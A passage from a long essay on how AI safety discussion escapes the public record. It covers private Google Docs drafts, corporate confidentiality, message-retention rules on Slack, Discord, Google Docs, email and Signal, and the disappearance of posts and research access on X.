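If many people are like Gloor, a remark that takes ten minutes to write in a draft would take thirty to fifty on a forum, and many people would not bother. Some of the text now missing from the public record would therefore never have been written if the only place to write it had been public. In that case, public discussion lost less than the number of private comments suggests, though the comments are just as interesting.

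Google Docs was also good software for discussing drafts. A comment sits beside the sentence it concerns, so people can keep track of several arguments at once. The author can invite one group of readers and then another, and revise as the comments arrive. On a blog, the author has to collect the comments and find the energy to revise a post that already feels finished.

Arnold pointed out that people also used these documents for planning. Someone would write down a plan, show it to a few people with different perspectives and revise it until each was willing to take on their part. Such a document may show why a group chose one course over another, but it is written to get the group to act, so usually no one thinks of publishing it.

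Dai's experience was almost the opposite of what these answers would predict, with private drafts making Dai more anxious about commenting than public posts did. A poor comment might mean no more invitations, and Dai had found a couple of important drafts only by luck. Dai also felt pressure to make a good first impression on people who never posted in public. Rohin Shah had felt something similar, though not strongly. Arnold called Dai's account "a significant update" and suggested that private drafts might be more comfortable mostly for the author, or for people who already knew one another well.

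A private document can be relaxing for people who are sure of their place in the group and stressful for everyone else. Even a complete copy of the comments could therefore misrepresent what readers thought, since a newcomer worried about being invited again has a reason not to tell the author that the whole argument is wrong.

### The case against broadcasting

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued more generally on LessWrong that people in the site's rationalist community systematically overestimated the benefits of public discussion.

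Christiano began by comparing the time needed to explain an idea privately with the time needed to write it up. If ten people each need an hour to understand an idea, explaining it to them one at a time takes twenty hours in total, ten of theirs and ten of the explainer's. If the explainer instead spends five hours writing an essay, the total is fifteen. As the number of readers grows, the writing time matters less, and private explanation takes almost twice as long in total. But explaining an idea to one listener, who can ask questions, is more efficient. Christiano guessed that it was roughly twice as efficient, which would cancel the essay's advantage.

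Several people disagreed. One said that conversation gives people access only to the thoughts of those they can talk to, and some people have much better things to say than others. An expert's time may also be worth far more than a listener's, so the time the two spend talking may be worth much more than twice the listener's time alone. Christiano had already granted that point.

The strongest reply, I think it fair to say on the historian's behalf, concerned mistakes.

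If a reader points out an error in a public thread, everyone else can see the correction. Someone who made the same error in a series of private conversations would have to find each listener again to correct it, and few people would bother. Zvi Mowshowitz, another LessWrong writer, added that people can cite a public text years later and build on it, which is valuable even if hardly anyone follows the link.

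This argument applies only partly to a shared Google Doc. Ten invited readers can see one another's corrections, and the author has to write the explanation only once. The group gets many of the advantages of publication, and the loss falls mainly on people outside it. That may be why such documents competed so well with forums.

Christiano added that his calculation was not why there were few good public explanations of his own research. People can believe a general argument for privacy and still leave their work private because they haven't had time to write it up.

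### Confidentiality at work

Employees of AI companies often don't decide for themselves whether to discuss their work publicly. OpenAI predicted in its charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as Axios reported in 2018. Clark said at the time that OpenAI was in the early stages of acting on this.

Companies also have commercial reasons for silence, and outsiders can rarely tell these from safety reasons. An unpublished training method may be dangerous, valuable to a competitor, or both. If Buck and Anders are right that a company with a big enough lead can disclose less, then how much outsiders learn depends partly on how close the competition is, whatever the companies believe about danger.

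Confidential work can also silence people on subjects that aren't confidential. A member of the LessWrong team advised a friend looking for alignment jobs, "Do not accept secrets lightly." Someone who holds one important secret has to check every public remark in case it gives something away, and may be unable to state the real reasons for a belief. The adviser thought this makes public discussion more trouble than it's worth for most people. If so, a confidentiality agreement that covers one project can keep an employee's views on many others out of the public record.

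A court can order a company to hand over what its employees wrote, even in private channels. An employee who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to write less or use self-deleting messages, as well as to move from a forum to Slack.

The usual objection to secrecy is that it may let a researcher work faster but slow the field, because outsiders cannot build on the results. Hubinger insisted on publishing by default for roughly this reason. The objection has less force against commercial secrets, which companies keep so that others cannot build on them.

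### Which reasons expire?

Some of these reasons never required secrecy. People who liked comments in the margin could have had them on a public page, and Arnold wanted a button that would publish a document together with its comments. Lack of time didn't require secrecy either, because an old document doesn't need the polish its author once thought necessary. MIRI's staff had meant for years to release a draft that Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, but they never managed a revision they were happy with. They eventually published it nearly as it was, with reminders of its age.

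Commercial secrets usually lose their value as competitors catch up or a method becomes obsolete. An organisation's worries about its current relationships also fade, at least in part. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, and a candid note about a 2016 grant is probably less awkward now than it was then. Material kept private for these reasons could be released after some years, although a company may see no benefit in making the effort.

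It is harder to say when research stops being dangerous to release. MIRI kept open the option of releasing results later, to everyone or only to groups it trusted, and expected to make better decisions once it understood where an idea led. Even a failed project could be dangerous to publish, because an idea that was no use for controlling AI might still help someone build it. This is a reason to withhold particular technical ideas, but a much weaker reason to withhold a project's dates, the names of the people who worked on it or a general account of why they stopped.

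The wish to be wrong in private may outlast the other reasons, though it sounds like the mildest. Competitors lose interest in an old training method, but a careless remark can embarrass its author decades later, as a 26-year-old email embarrassed Bostrom. Thrasymachus wanted mistakes kept off the permanent record altogether, and publishing them after ten years would not meet that wish. People who expect their drafts to become public eventually may also start polishing their comments again, or stop writing them.

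## What do Slack, Discord, Google Docs, email and Signal keep?

Slack deletes messages on its free plan after a year. Discord keeps messages, and Google keeps documents, until someone deletes them or an account lapses. An email lasts as long as the sender or any recipient keeps a copy, and Signal users can set their messages to disappear within seconds. These rules don't depend on how much a conversation mattered, and few people who explained why they preferred private channels mentioned the rules.

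### Slack

Slack, a chat service owned by Salesforce, gives each group a workspace divided into channels. Every member of the workspace can open a "public" channel, but outsiders, search engines and web archives can't, because reading it requires a login.

How long Slack keeps a group's messages depends on whether the group pays. Slack used to hide old messages on its free plan without deleting them, so a group could recover its history by upgrading. On 26 August 2024, according to Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces*, the company began permanently deleting free-plan messages and files more than a year old. Members can read the last 90 days of history. Slack hides the rest of the past year's history but restores access if the group starts paying.

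If a volunteer group opened a free Slack workspace on 1 January 2019 and posted at a steady rate from then on, most of its messages would no longer exist by 6 December 2026.

| When the group wrote them | Days | Share of all messages | State on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2019 to 5 December 2025 | 2,531 | 87% | Deleted |
| 6 December 2025 to 6 September 2026 | 275 | 10% | Stored but hidden |
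| 7 September to 5 December 2026 | 90 | 3% | Readable |

The group can read about 3% of its messages, and Slack still stores about 13%. The group could have saved everything by upgrading as late as 25 August 2024, but the next day more than four and a half years of its messages became eligible for deletion.

Real groups don't post at a steady rate. Slack would still store about half of this group's messages if its output had doubled every year, but less than 0.5 per cent if its output had halved every year. Either way, Slack deletes the earliest discussions first, including those in which the members decided what the group was for. A free workspace has no messages left a year after people stop posting. If the inactive field-builders' Slack in AISafety.com's directory was on the free plan, Slack has probably deleted everything people wrote there before December 2025.

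Owners can shorten the record further. Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces* describes a setting that deletes messages after 90 days, so a later upgrade can't restore them. Registered charities are better placed because Slack offers eligible nonprofits a free or discounted upgrade, but a student club or an informal reading group may not qualify.

Special arrangements can end at short notice. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source software projects, had used a free Slack enterprise account for ten years. On 16 June 2025, it warned its community that Slack was withdrawing this support and that the free plan's limits would apply four days later (CNCF, 2025). Its administrators planned to back up the history of every public channel. A volunteer group might have nobody able to do that in four days.

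On paid plans, Slack keeps everything for the life of the workspace by default. Owners can also have Slack record edits and deletions, so a company's archive may include the original text of messages that senders later changed or deleted. Owners can instead set an expiry period, after which Slack permanently deletes messages, even ones that members have pinned or saved. Deleting a channel destroys its messages whatever the retention settings are. Some owners can hide messages from employees while keeping them available for export, so an employee may think a conversation is gone when the company still has it.

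When two organisations share a channel through Slack Connect, each one's retention settings apply only to its own members' messages. If an AI company deletes messages after 90 days and an outside evaluator keeps everything, then a year after an exchange the channel would contain the evaluator's questions but not the company's answers.

The usual way to get messages out of Slack is an export, which Slack's *Export your workspace data* describes as a ZIP file of messages in JSON, a structured text format. On the free plan, owners and administrators can export the past year of messages from public channels, with links to files instead of the files themselves. Members can read only the last 90 days of messages, so an export should still recover older ones they can no longer see, though its file links also go back only 90 days.

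Private channels and direct messages are much harder to export. On the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Slack rejects an owner's application to export them unless the owner has a valid legal demand, the members' consent, or a requirement or right under the law. Owners on more expensive plans can get approval to run these exports themselves. The largest customers can also collect the files through an application programming interface (API), which lets software request data from a platform. A large company can therefore preserve nearly everything its staff write in Slack, while a volunteer group has to act within a year to save even its public channels.

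A workspace also depends on one person, whom Slack calls the primary owner. Only the primary owner can delete the workspace or transfer it to someone else. If that person created it without a formal link to an organisation, Slack treats them as the customer. According to Slack's *Transfer ownership of a workspace or org*, the owner enters a password and the transfer happens immediately. If the owner leaves without doing this, *Understand the primary owner role* says only that Slack may be able to help. This is a risk for a student group whose founder has graduated and stopped checking a university email address.

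### Discord

Discord started in 2015 as a chat service for gamers. Its communities, called servers, each have their own channels. The research group EleutherAI formed on Discord in 2020 to build open language models. Anyone can join its server and read what members have written about training models and studying how they work.

Web archives normally miss conversations on Discord. An archive's crawler follows links and saves the pages it receives. A Discord invitation link leads to a page asking the visitor to join, and the messages load inside the app after a login, so the crawler saves the invitation page but none of the conversation. Search engines have the same problem.

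Researchers have nevertheless collected Discord messages in bulk. In *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) found 31,673 servers in Discord's public directory and used its API to download the messages in the public channels of a random tenth of them. They collected 2.05 billion messages from 3,167 servers, dating back to 2015. Nobody could have collected a similar ten-year record from free Slack workspaces.

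The collection is less useful for the history of AI safety than its size suggests. Each server in the directory had a one-in-ten chance of selection, and the directory lists only servers with at least 1,000 members, so a reading group of 60 people could not be included. To protect users, Aquino and colleagues replaced each username with a consistent pseudonym. A reader can follow an argument between two people without knowing who they were, which is enough to study how communities behave but not to find out who first proposed an idea.

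Discord keeps messages until someone deletes them. Users can delete their own messages if they still have access to the conversation, and people with the right permissions can delete a channel or a whole server. Discord keeps database backups for only 30 to 45 days.

When a user deletes their account, Discord keeps their messages but unlinks them from the account. Discord may also delete accounts unused for two years, so someone who leaves the field and stops logging in could lose credit for everything they wrote there.

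Users can ask Discord for a copy of their data, but according to Discord's *What is a Data Package?*, the copy includes only the messages they sent, with dates and links to attachments. Even the owner of a server gets only its settings, its list of channels and a log of administrative actions, with none of the other members' messages. To save a whole discussion, the owner needs separate software, or many members have to combine their packages.

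Discord has a clearer procedure than Slack for a missing owner. An administrator or moderator can ask to take over if the owner has not used their account for at least a month. Discord then gives the owner seven days to object and treats silence as consent. But the server must have at least 100 active members by Discord's count, and many local AI safety groups are probably smaller. If the owner of a smaller server disappears, the messages stay where they are, but there may be no way for anyone else to take charge of them.

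### Google Docs

Google Docs can preserve an argument in more detail than a forum, though mostly for people who already have access. Google saves dated versions of a document with the editors' names, but it sometimes merges versions to save space. Someone with editing rights can see how a paragraph read before a critic objected to it.

The objection itself may be in a comment. When an author resolves a comment, it moves from the margin to a list that people with commenting rights can still read. Authors have good reason to do this, since a long exchange is hard to follow in a narrow column and open comments make a finished document look unfinished. People with view-only access normally see neither the comments nor the earlier versions.

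To make a draft public, the author usually pasted the text into a blog post or saved it as a PDF, and the comments stayed in the original document. A person copying a document within Google Docs can include the comments, even resolved ones, but the copy starts a new version history. If one of the drafts that Wei Dai described had 45 comments, its readers on LessWrong would probably see none of them. Some of the argument may be missing from the comments too, because people also reply to drafts by email.

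A few influential reports first appeared as public Google documents. In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* linked Alignment Forum readers to a Google Drive folder containing a long report for Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the world, along with a quantitative model written in Python. Cotra wanted feedback and asked people not to spread the work in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting its main graphics on Facebook or Twitter. The work might contain mistakes, and its conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's official view.

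Well over a hundred later posts and comments, some from 2026, link to that announcement. But the announcement is only a few paragraphs long, and the argument is in the folder. A reader named Aaron found Ajeya's post on LessWrong and reposted it on the EA Forum with permission. That copy also links to a Google Drive folder for the report. If the owner closed or moved the folder, both announcements and the links to them would remain, but readers would have to find the report somewhere else.

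The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, used the same method a year later. *ARC's first technical report* is a short announcement that links to a Google Doc, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampered with the camera, the picture could look fine even though the diamond was gone. The AI would have to detect the tampering to predict the false picture, and the problem was how to train it to report the tampering.

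ARC's document still opened on 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, fetched a copy. The site used the document's export address, which returns the text as an ordinary web page that is easier to archive than the Google Docs app. Anyone can preserve a public Google Doc the same way.

The exported text has footnotes but no margin comments. In the acknowledgements, Christiano and colleagues thank Buck Shlegeris, Jon Uesato, Carl Shulman and "especially Holden Karnofsky" for discussions and comments. A historian can learn who helped, but not what they objected to or what changed as a result.

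A live document can also change after people have cited it. ARC's report says that its writers were optimistic about significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. There is no sign that anyone has altered that forecast, but anyone with editing rights could have, and ordinary viewers can't check the version history. A dated copy is therefore better evidence of what people read in 2021 than the live link.

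Who controls a Google Doc depends on the kind of account it's in. A document in a personal account belongs to the account holder, and Google may delete personal accounts that nobody has used for two years, along with their documents. Anything the owner moves to the bin disappears after 30 days. In an organisation's account, an administrator can transfer a departing employee's files to a colleague, but has to remember to do so before deleting the account. Search engines can't read a restricted document, and they often miss one that anyone with the link can open.

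### Email

The sender and every recipient of an email have their own copies, so the message survives unless all of them lose or delete it. If each person independently has a 10% chance of still having their copy after twenty years, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of people who originally had one. That is 19% for two people and 88% for twenty.

The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows why a message to a mailing list is more likely to survive than a letter to one friend. The private Extropians emails may have survived this way. The calculation fails when all the copies depend on one decision. If twenty colleagues use their employer's email and the employer deletes messages after two years, a single setting can delete all twenty copies. Companies may also delete a mailbox some time after its owner leaves.

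Emails that survive are convenient for historians. Each one normally records its sender, recipients and date, and often which message it answers. It also includes its attachments, whereas Slack and Discord exports contain only links to files. Gmail users can download their mail in a standard format that many programs can open. But search engines and web archives can't access emails unless they were sent to a mailing list with a public archive.

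### Signal

Signal is an encrypted messaging app that stores messages on the participants' phones and computers. The organisation that runs it keeps no readable copy, so it has no archive to open to researchers.

Signal users can set messages to delete themselves after a fixed time, from a few seconds to four weeks. The timer starts for the sender when they send the message and for the recipient when they read it, and it applies only to messages sent after someone turns it on. Without a timer, a message can last as long as the phone it is on, or longer if the phone's owner backs it up or moves the history to a new phone.

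Messages deleted by a timer are harder to recover than those deleted in most other ways. A volunteer group on Slack has a year to notice that a conversation mattered, but a group using a one-day timer on Signal has only a day. Recipients can still take screenshots, so embarrassing or surprising remarks are more likely to survive than the ordinary messages around them. Employers that use such timers may have to turn them off when they expect a lawsuit, and deleted company messages have been disputed in court.

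### The rules compared

These are the usual rules in late 2026. An organisation's own settings can change several of them.

| Channel | Who controls it | What goes, and when | What an export contains | If the owner leaves | Search engines and web archives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, free plan | The primary owner | Hidden after 90 days, deleted after a year | Public channels, up to a year back; links to files | Slack may help but doesn't guarantee it | No access |
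| Slack, paid plans | The organisation or primary owner | Nothing by default; owners can set an expiry period | Public channels; private ones with approval | A company can usually appoint someone else if it plans ahead | No access |
| Discord | The server's owner, and each user for their own messages | Only what someone deletes; names may go with old accounts | A user's own messages; links to attachments | A moderator can apply to take over a server with 100 members | Normally miss the messages, even on open servers |
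| Google Docs | The document's owner or their employer | Binned files after 30 days; personal accounts may go after two unused years | The text; comments only in some formats | An employer can transfer the files; a personal document may go with its account | Can reach some public documents, usually without comments |
| Email | Everyone with a copy, or their employers | Whatever each person or employer deletes | Whole messages with attachments | Other people's copies remain | No access unless a list has a public archive |
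| Signal | Everyone with a copy | After a few seconds to four weeks if someone sets a timer | Whatever is still on a device or in a backup | Other people's copies remain until any timer ends | No access |

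## What has happened to AI safety discussion on Twitter/X?

Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in July 2023, is one of the main places where people in AI safety argue. Most of their posts there are public at first, but they disappear from public view when people delete them, close their accounts or restrict who can read them. In 2023 the company also made posts harder to read without an account and far more expensive to collect. Small collections have since become cheaper, so a historian who knows what to look for can buy copies of posts that are still public.

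### Why people's posts on X matter

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of linked posts on X explaining his concerns about safety. The announcement drew more than 100 million views, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*. Another Anthropic employee added that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade. The two statements led to a burst of news coverage.

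Axios compares X to a live group chat for people obsessed with AI. They announce models, papers, new jobs and departures there, and argue about them before most journalists catch up. Researchers were already influential on Twitter long before Musk bought it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the purchase, many of the people who would join the race that followed already knew each other from the site. This community is still a tiny fraction of X's users.

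Some of these posts are first-hand evidence about important events. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever should jump ship for xAI or Tesla* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a post by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the firing: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." The post does not describe what the board had discussed.

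X also has a good deal of ordinary argument that never reaches the forums. One LessWrong user complained about this in *Why is a significant amount of content by some rationality adjacent people*. The main example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was much more active on Twitter than on LessWrong. The user didn't want a Twitter account and was reading posts through Nitter, software that displays public tweets without a login. The user asked why someone couldn't copy the posts to LessWrong's section for short remarks.

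Several people replied that most tweets wouldn't belong on LessWrong. One said that some of their tweets might eventually become a post or comment there, but only after a complete rewrite. Another used Twitter mostly to reply to people, more to convince onlookers or correct the record than to talk with the person. The user who started the discussion answered that many of Yudkowsky's tweets took a lot of effort and that some had already become full LessWrong posts.

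Nobody in the thread disputed the claim about Yudkowsky, but nobody counted anyone's posts either. The replies also suggest a reason to be careful when using tweets as evidence, since a reply written to win over an audience may differ from what the same person would have told a colleague in a Google Doc comment.

### How posts disappear

The simplest way for a post to disappear is for its author to delete it. In 2023, after *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for strict international limits on AI, someone on Twitter asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that there should be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", with a sustainable food supply, because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the tweet because he worried that some people would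 read it as advocating a nuclear first strike.

By then other people had copied the wording, and they kept arguing about what he had meant. The text is still in the public record, but readers now depend on copies made by people with opinions about it. A copy that leaves out his reason for deleting the tweet could easily mislead readers.

All of an account's posts disappear from view when its owner closes it or the company suspends it, although the company may later reverse a suspension. Posts can also be lost when an account is left unused. In May 2023 Musk announced a purge of accounts that had been inactive for several years, then said the company would archive them. According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that copies websites that may disappear, Twitter also began counting accounts as inactive after 30 days without a login, down from six months. Its policy allows permanent removal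 after "prolonged inactivity". Someone who left AI safety in 2019 and stopped logging in to Twitter could therefore lose their posts without deciding to delete them.

An owner can also keep an account but let only approved followers read it. The LessWrong complaint about X began when Aella, a writer well known in the rationalist community, appeared to have done this. People in the same thread were arguing about how sincere some of her tweets had been, and one of them offered to defend specific examples but could no longer search for any because the account was private. Aella could reopen the account, so this kind of loss may be temporary.

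When someone deletes a post, other people's replies stay up, and a reader may have to guess what they were answering. Something similar happened to a correction about Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, written on 2 April 2023 by a Twitter user taking part in Birdwatch, a scheme that let volunteers attach explanatory notes to misleading tweets. A copy survives as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023). Its writer, whom the archive identifies only by a long code, said that Yudkowsky had called for international treaties but "does not call for nuclear strikes".

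The archived page doesn't show the tweet that the volunteer was correcting. Birdwatch Archive had stopped displaying tweets, citing the platform's instability, and the page has only a link that works if the tweet still exists. Without the tweet, a reader can guess that someone had accused Yudkowsky of wanting nuclear strikes, but can't know who made the accusation or how.

Pictures and videos may disappear from a tweet even if the text stays up. Archive Team found that a Twitter video from 2014 still played in 2022 but no longer did in 2026, although the tweet was still there. This matters for the record of AI safety discussion because people often post a screenshot of a paper or a chatbot's answer with only a short comment.

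Press copies preserve some of the most newsworthy posts. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, announced on X that they were leaving. Leike's announcement was just "I resigned". The Daily Dot reproduced it, along with a reply from Logan Kilpatrick of Google that read "Keep fighting the good fight", followed by a saluting emoji. In the Daily Dot's embedded copy of the reply, a question mark has replaced the emoji, so someone who had only that copy might think Kilpatrick was asking Leike a question.

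People don't always delete tweets that embarrass them. In February 2022 Sutskever tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious", and many people mocked him for it. More than two years later, when he left OpenAI, Futurism noted that he had neither explained the remark nor deleted it.

### How many posts disappear?

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) provides the best short-term measurement of how many tweets disappear. Pew collected nearly 5 million public tweets in real time between 8 March and 27 April 2023, then checked daily until 15 June whether each was still publicly visible. By the end, 18% were no longer visible.

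Pew Research Center used Twitter's error codes to sort the missing tweets. "Not Found" meant that the tweet was gone but the account still existed. "Authorization Error" meant that the whole account was unavailable, because its owner had deleted it or made it private, or because Twitter had suspended it. Account-level losses made up 60% of the missing tweets, or about 11 of every 100 tweets studied. Single deletions made up the other 40%, or about 7 of every 100. Because one code covered all the account-level losses, it doesn't show how many were suspensions.

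Most losses happened quickly. About 3% of tweets were gone within a day and 10% within a week, so someone who collects posts once a month will miss many of the tweets that disappear. Another 6% of the tweets disappeared but later came back, perhaps because a private account became public again or Twitter lifted a suspension.

Even a modest rate of loss can leave many conversations incomplete. If each post has an 18% chance of disappearing, independently of the others, a ten-post exchange has about a 14% chance (0.82¹⁰) of surviving whole. Pew found only 12% of replies missing, and if that rate applies to nine of the ten posts, the chance rises to about 26%.

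But losses aren't independent, because closing an account removes every post in it. Suppose two people wrote five posts each. The table compares three ways an average of 18% of posts could disappear. The middle row uses Pew's 60/40 split, so each account has a 10.8% chance of vanishing, and each post in a surviving account has about an 8% chance of deletion.

| How posts disappear | Chance that all ten survive | Chance that at least one person's five posts all vanish |
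|---|---|---|
| One at a time, independently | 14% | 0.04% |
| Pew's mixture of account losses and single deletions | 34% | 20% |
| Only when a whole account vanishes | 67% | 33% |

Clustered losses leave more exchanges intact than scattered losses do, but they are also much more likely to remove one side of an argument entirely. A historian might find that worse, because when one post out of ten is missing, the other nine often make clear roughly what it said. If a critic's account is gone, the reader may have five answers and none of the criticisms.

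Pew's rate probably overstates how quickly AI safety posts disappear. Its sample covered the whole of Twitter, whereas AI safety researchers on X typically write in English and have real profiles that they want colleagues to find. In Pew's sample, nearly half of the Turkish-language tweets disappeared, as did more than half of those from accounts with the default profile picture. Missing tweets also tended to come from newer, unverified accounts with few followers.

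However, three months is short compared with a history of more than ten years. An established researcher may leave last week's posts alone and then delete thousands before starting a new job. Researchers have estimated that people sent nearly 3 trillion tweets in Twitter's first sixteen years, and that about two-thirds were no longer publicly accessible by the time Musk bought it. The missing two-thirds include tweets from spam accounts that Twitter had removed, so the estimate isn't a good guide to AI safety researchers' accounts either.

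The loss of pictures also looks much larger over a longer period. *THIS Was Twitter* (2024) describes a collection of location-tagged tweets posted between September 2013 and March 2023. The tweets included 1.675 billion images, and 800.3 million of them (48%) could still be downloaded in early 2024. Few of the images had anything to do with AI. Measuring the loss for AI safety would require comparing old copies of the relevant accounts with what is still up.

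### The restrictions of 2023

For most of its history, Twitter was unusually easy to study. It opened its first API in September 2006, which let outside programs collect public tweets for free. A later version for academics could also search the full archive of past tweets. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested the academic version and found that it could return almost all the tweets matching a search. Tweets that had disappeared before the search were missing.

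In 2023 the company withdrew most of this access in stages:

- On 2 February it announced that free access to the API would end. The change was due a week later, but the company postponed it several times.
- On 29 March it published the new prices. A basic plan cost $100 a month and let the customer collect 10,000 tweets. Plans for large customers ran from $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab's *Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing a big chunk of Internet research* (2023). A free plan remained, but it could only post tweets, not read them.
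- In mid-April people without an account lost the ability to search Twitter.
- On 30 June the company stopped showing any tweets to people who weren't logged in. It also limited how many posts each user could view: 10,000 a day for paying subscribers, 1,000 for ordinary accounts and 500 for new ones. Musk blamed "EXTREME levels of data scraping", meaning the automatic copying of web pages.
- On 5 July it quietly let visitors view individual tweets again. They still needed an account to read a thread or look through someone's posts.

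Academics lost their separate route to the data when the company dismantled its academic programme. It told researchers to use the paid plans while it looked for unspecified "new ways to continue serving" them. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics and journalists, pointed out that the basic plan's monthly allowance was about 0.3% of what a researcher could previously collect for free in one day.

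The end of access also stopped existing collections. PolitiTweet, a public archive of tweets by public figures, had preserved tweets that were later deleted. It stopped adding new ones on 3 April 2023, when Twitter cut off its access. Harvard's *Geotweet Archive v2.0*, a collection for academics that began in October 2012, ends on 12 July 2023 for the same reason. Both still have what they collected earlier, but neither has a record of what was posted or deleted after those dates.

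These changes moved part of X out of the public record. Anyone can usually still open a single post from a link, but a thread or a person's list of posts is now closer to a semi-private channel. Someone without an account who follows a link to a thread like Coxon's will normally see the first post and miss the explanation below it.

Archive Team reports that the Wayback Machine can no longer save pages from X directly. Two smaller services, archive.today and Ghostarchive, still can, and Ghostarchive does so by logging in with its own account. People can therefore preserve a particular post if they think of it in time, but the automatic copying that saved many old blog posts no longer works well for X.

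The Library of Congress has not opened its collection of tweets to researchers, and even if it does, the collection is unlikely to include everyday arguments about AI safety from after 2017. In April 2010 the library announced that it would acquire every public tweet since March 2006, which seemed likely to solve the problem. But researchers were still waiting for access in 2016, and in 2017 the library decided to keep only tweets about major news.

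### Why lists of tweet identifiers became hard to use

Twitter's rules limited the sharing of full tweets, so researchers often published only the tweets' identifiers, the numbers in their web addresses. Another researcher could submit the list to Twitter's API and retrieve the text, author and date of every tweet that was still public. Free software made this easy. One command in Datasette's *twitter-to-sqlite* fetches the tweets on a list, and another can find the earlier tweets they replied to.

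This system helped people who had changed their minds about a tweet. If they deleted it, its identifier stayed on the list but no longer led to anything, so each new attempt to fetch the tweets was likely to find fewer of them.

Such a dataset may not include the text of the tweets. For example, the public data for *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), which counted views of tweets over time, consist of identifiers, dates and view counts. These are enough to check the study's calculations, but a historian can't read the tweets until someone fetches them.

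The 2023 prices made fetching large numbers of tweets impractical. On the $100-a-month plan, recovering a list of one million tweets would have taken 100 months and cost $10,000, and people would have kept deleting tweets in the meantime. Researchers who had saved the full text didn't need to fetch it again, but the rules still limited what they could share.

### The effect on research

In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, with more than 610,000 citations. The number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2023, but fell by 13% after Twitter started charging for access to its data.

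For every 100 studies published the year before, another 25% rise would have meant 125. The field published 87, about 30% fewer than that. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the prices, because growth could have slowed anyway and some researchers may have left for other reasons. It may also be too early to see the full effect. Murtfeldt and colleagues think that much of the 2024 research used tweets collected before the shutdown, and they expect a further decline.

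The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers affected by the changes. According to CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023), they had cancelled or halted more than 100 projects, or moved them to other platforms. About half were increasingly worried that studying X could get them into legal trouble. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform, in July 2023.

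The survey covered only affected researchers, so it can't show what share of all Twitter research stopped. But it helps explain why they didn't simply copy tweets from the website. Researchers writing in *Nature Human Behaviour* warned that collecting data outside the official channels would probably break the platforms' terms and leave them in a legal grey area, the University of Bath reported.

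Most of this work was about subjects such as misinformation, elections and public health, so its decline is only indirect evidence about AI safety. Historians of AI safety mainly lose the methods and the extra copies of tweets. A public-health researcher who collected tweets containing a certain word, or from a group of accounts, might also have saved some that were useful to someone else, and fewer people now collect tweets this way.

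### Prices and researcher access in late 2026

In February 2026 X changed its API prices again, introducing a plan with no monthly fee under which customers pay for each item they request. *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reported that free access would continue only for apps that served the public good. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, described the new plan as a replacement for two fixed plans, which by then cost $200 and $5,000 a month. According to maxrave.dev's *X is moving legacy Basic API plans to pay-per-use*, X would move the remaining customers of the $200 plan on 1 June, and those who refused would lose access.

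X now charges half a cent to read a post. The $100 plan in 2023 cost twice as much per post and required customers to buy 10,000 at once. Customers who want to read more than 3 million posts a month must negotiate a contract for large users. According to X's *How billing works*, the charges apply both to looking up posts by identifier and to searching the full archive.

| Posts requested | Cost at late-2026 prices | Time needed under the monthly cap |
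|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $25 | One month or less |
| 1 million | $5,000 | One month or less |
| 10 million | $50,000 | Four months |

This is an improvement for someone writing a history of AI safety, because a few thousand posts by one researcher would cost less than a hardback book. The bigger difficulty is that X can sell only posts that are still on the site, and the historian has to know which accounts to ask for.

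Most academics still cannot study the whole platform. At these prices, repeating Pew's study would mean paying up to $25,000 a day to check 5 million posts, and the first day's check would exceed the monthly cap.

European law may bring back free access for some researchers. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to the platforms' public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the law, including X's treatment of researchers. Researchers could no longer get the data independently, and X's application procedure was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

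The Commission's reasons became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who had obtained the decision, posted a partly redacted copy on X and called it a secret censorship decision (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access*).

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised to process researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping. The Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the company six months to do this, so the deadline is in January 2027. An outside auditor will then check the results. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit,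 but the Commission accepted it and asked X to take several clarifications into account.

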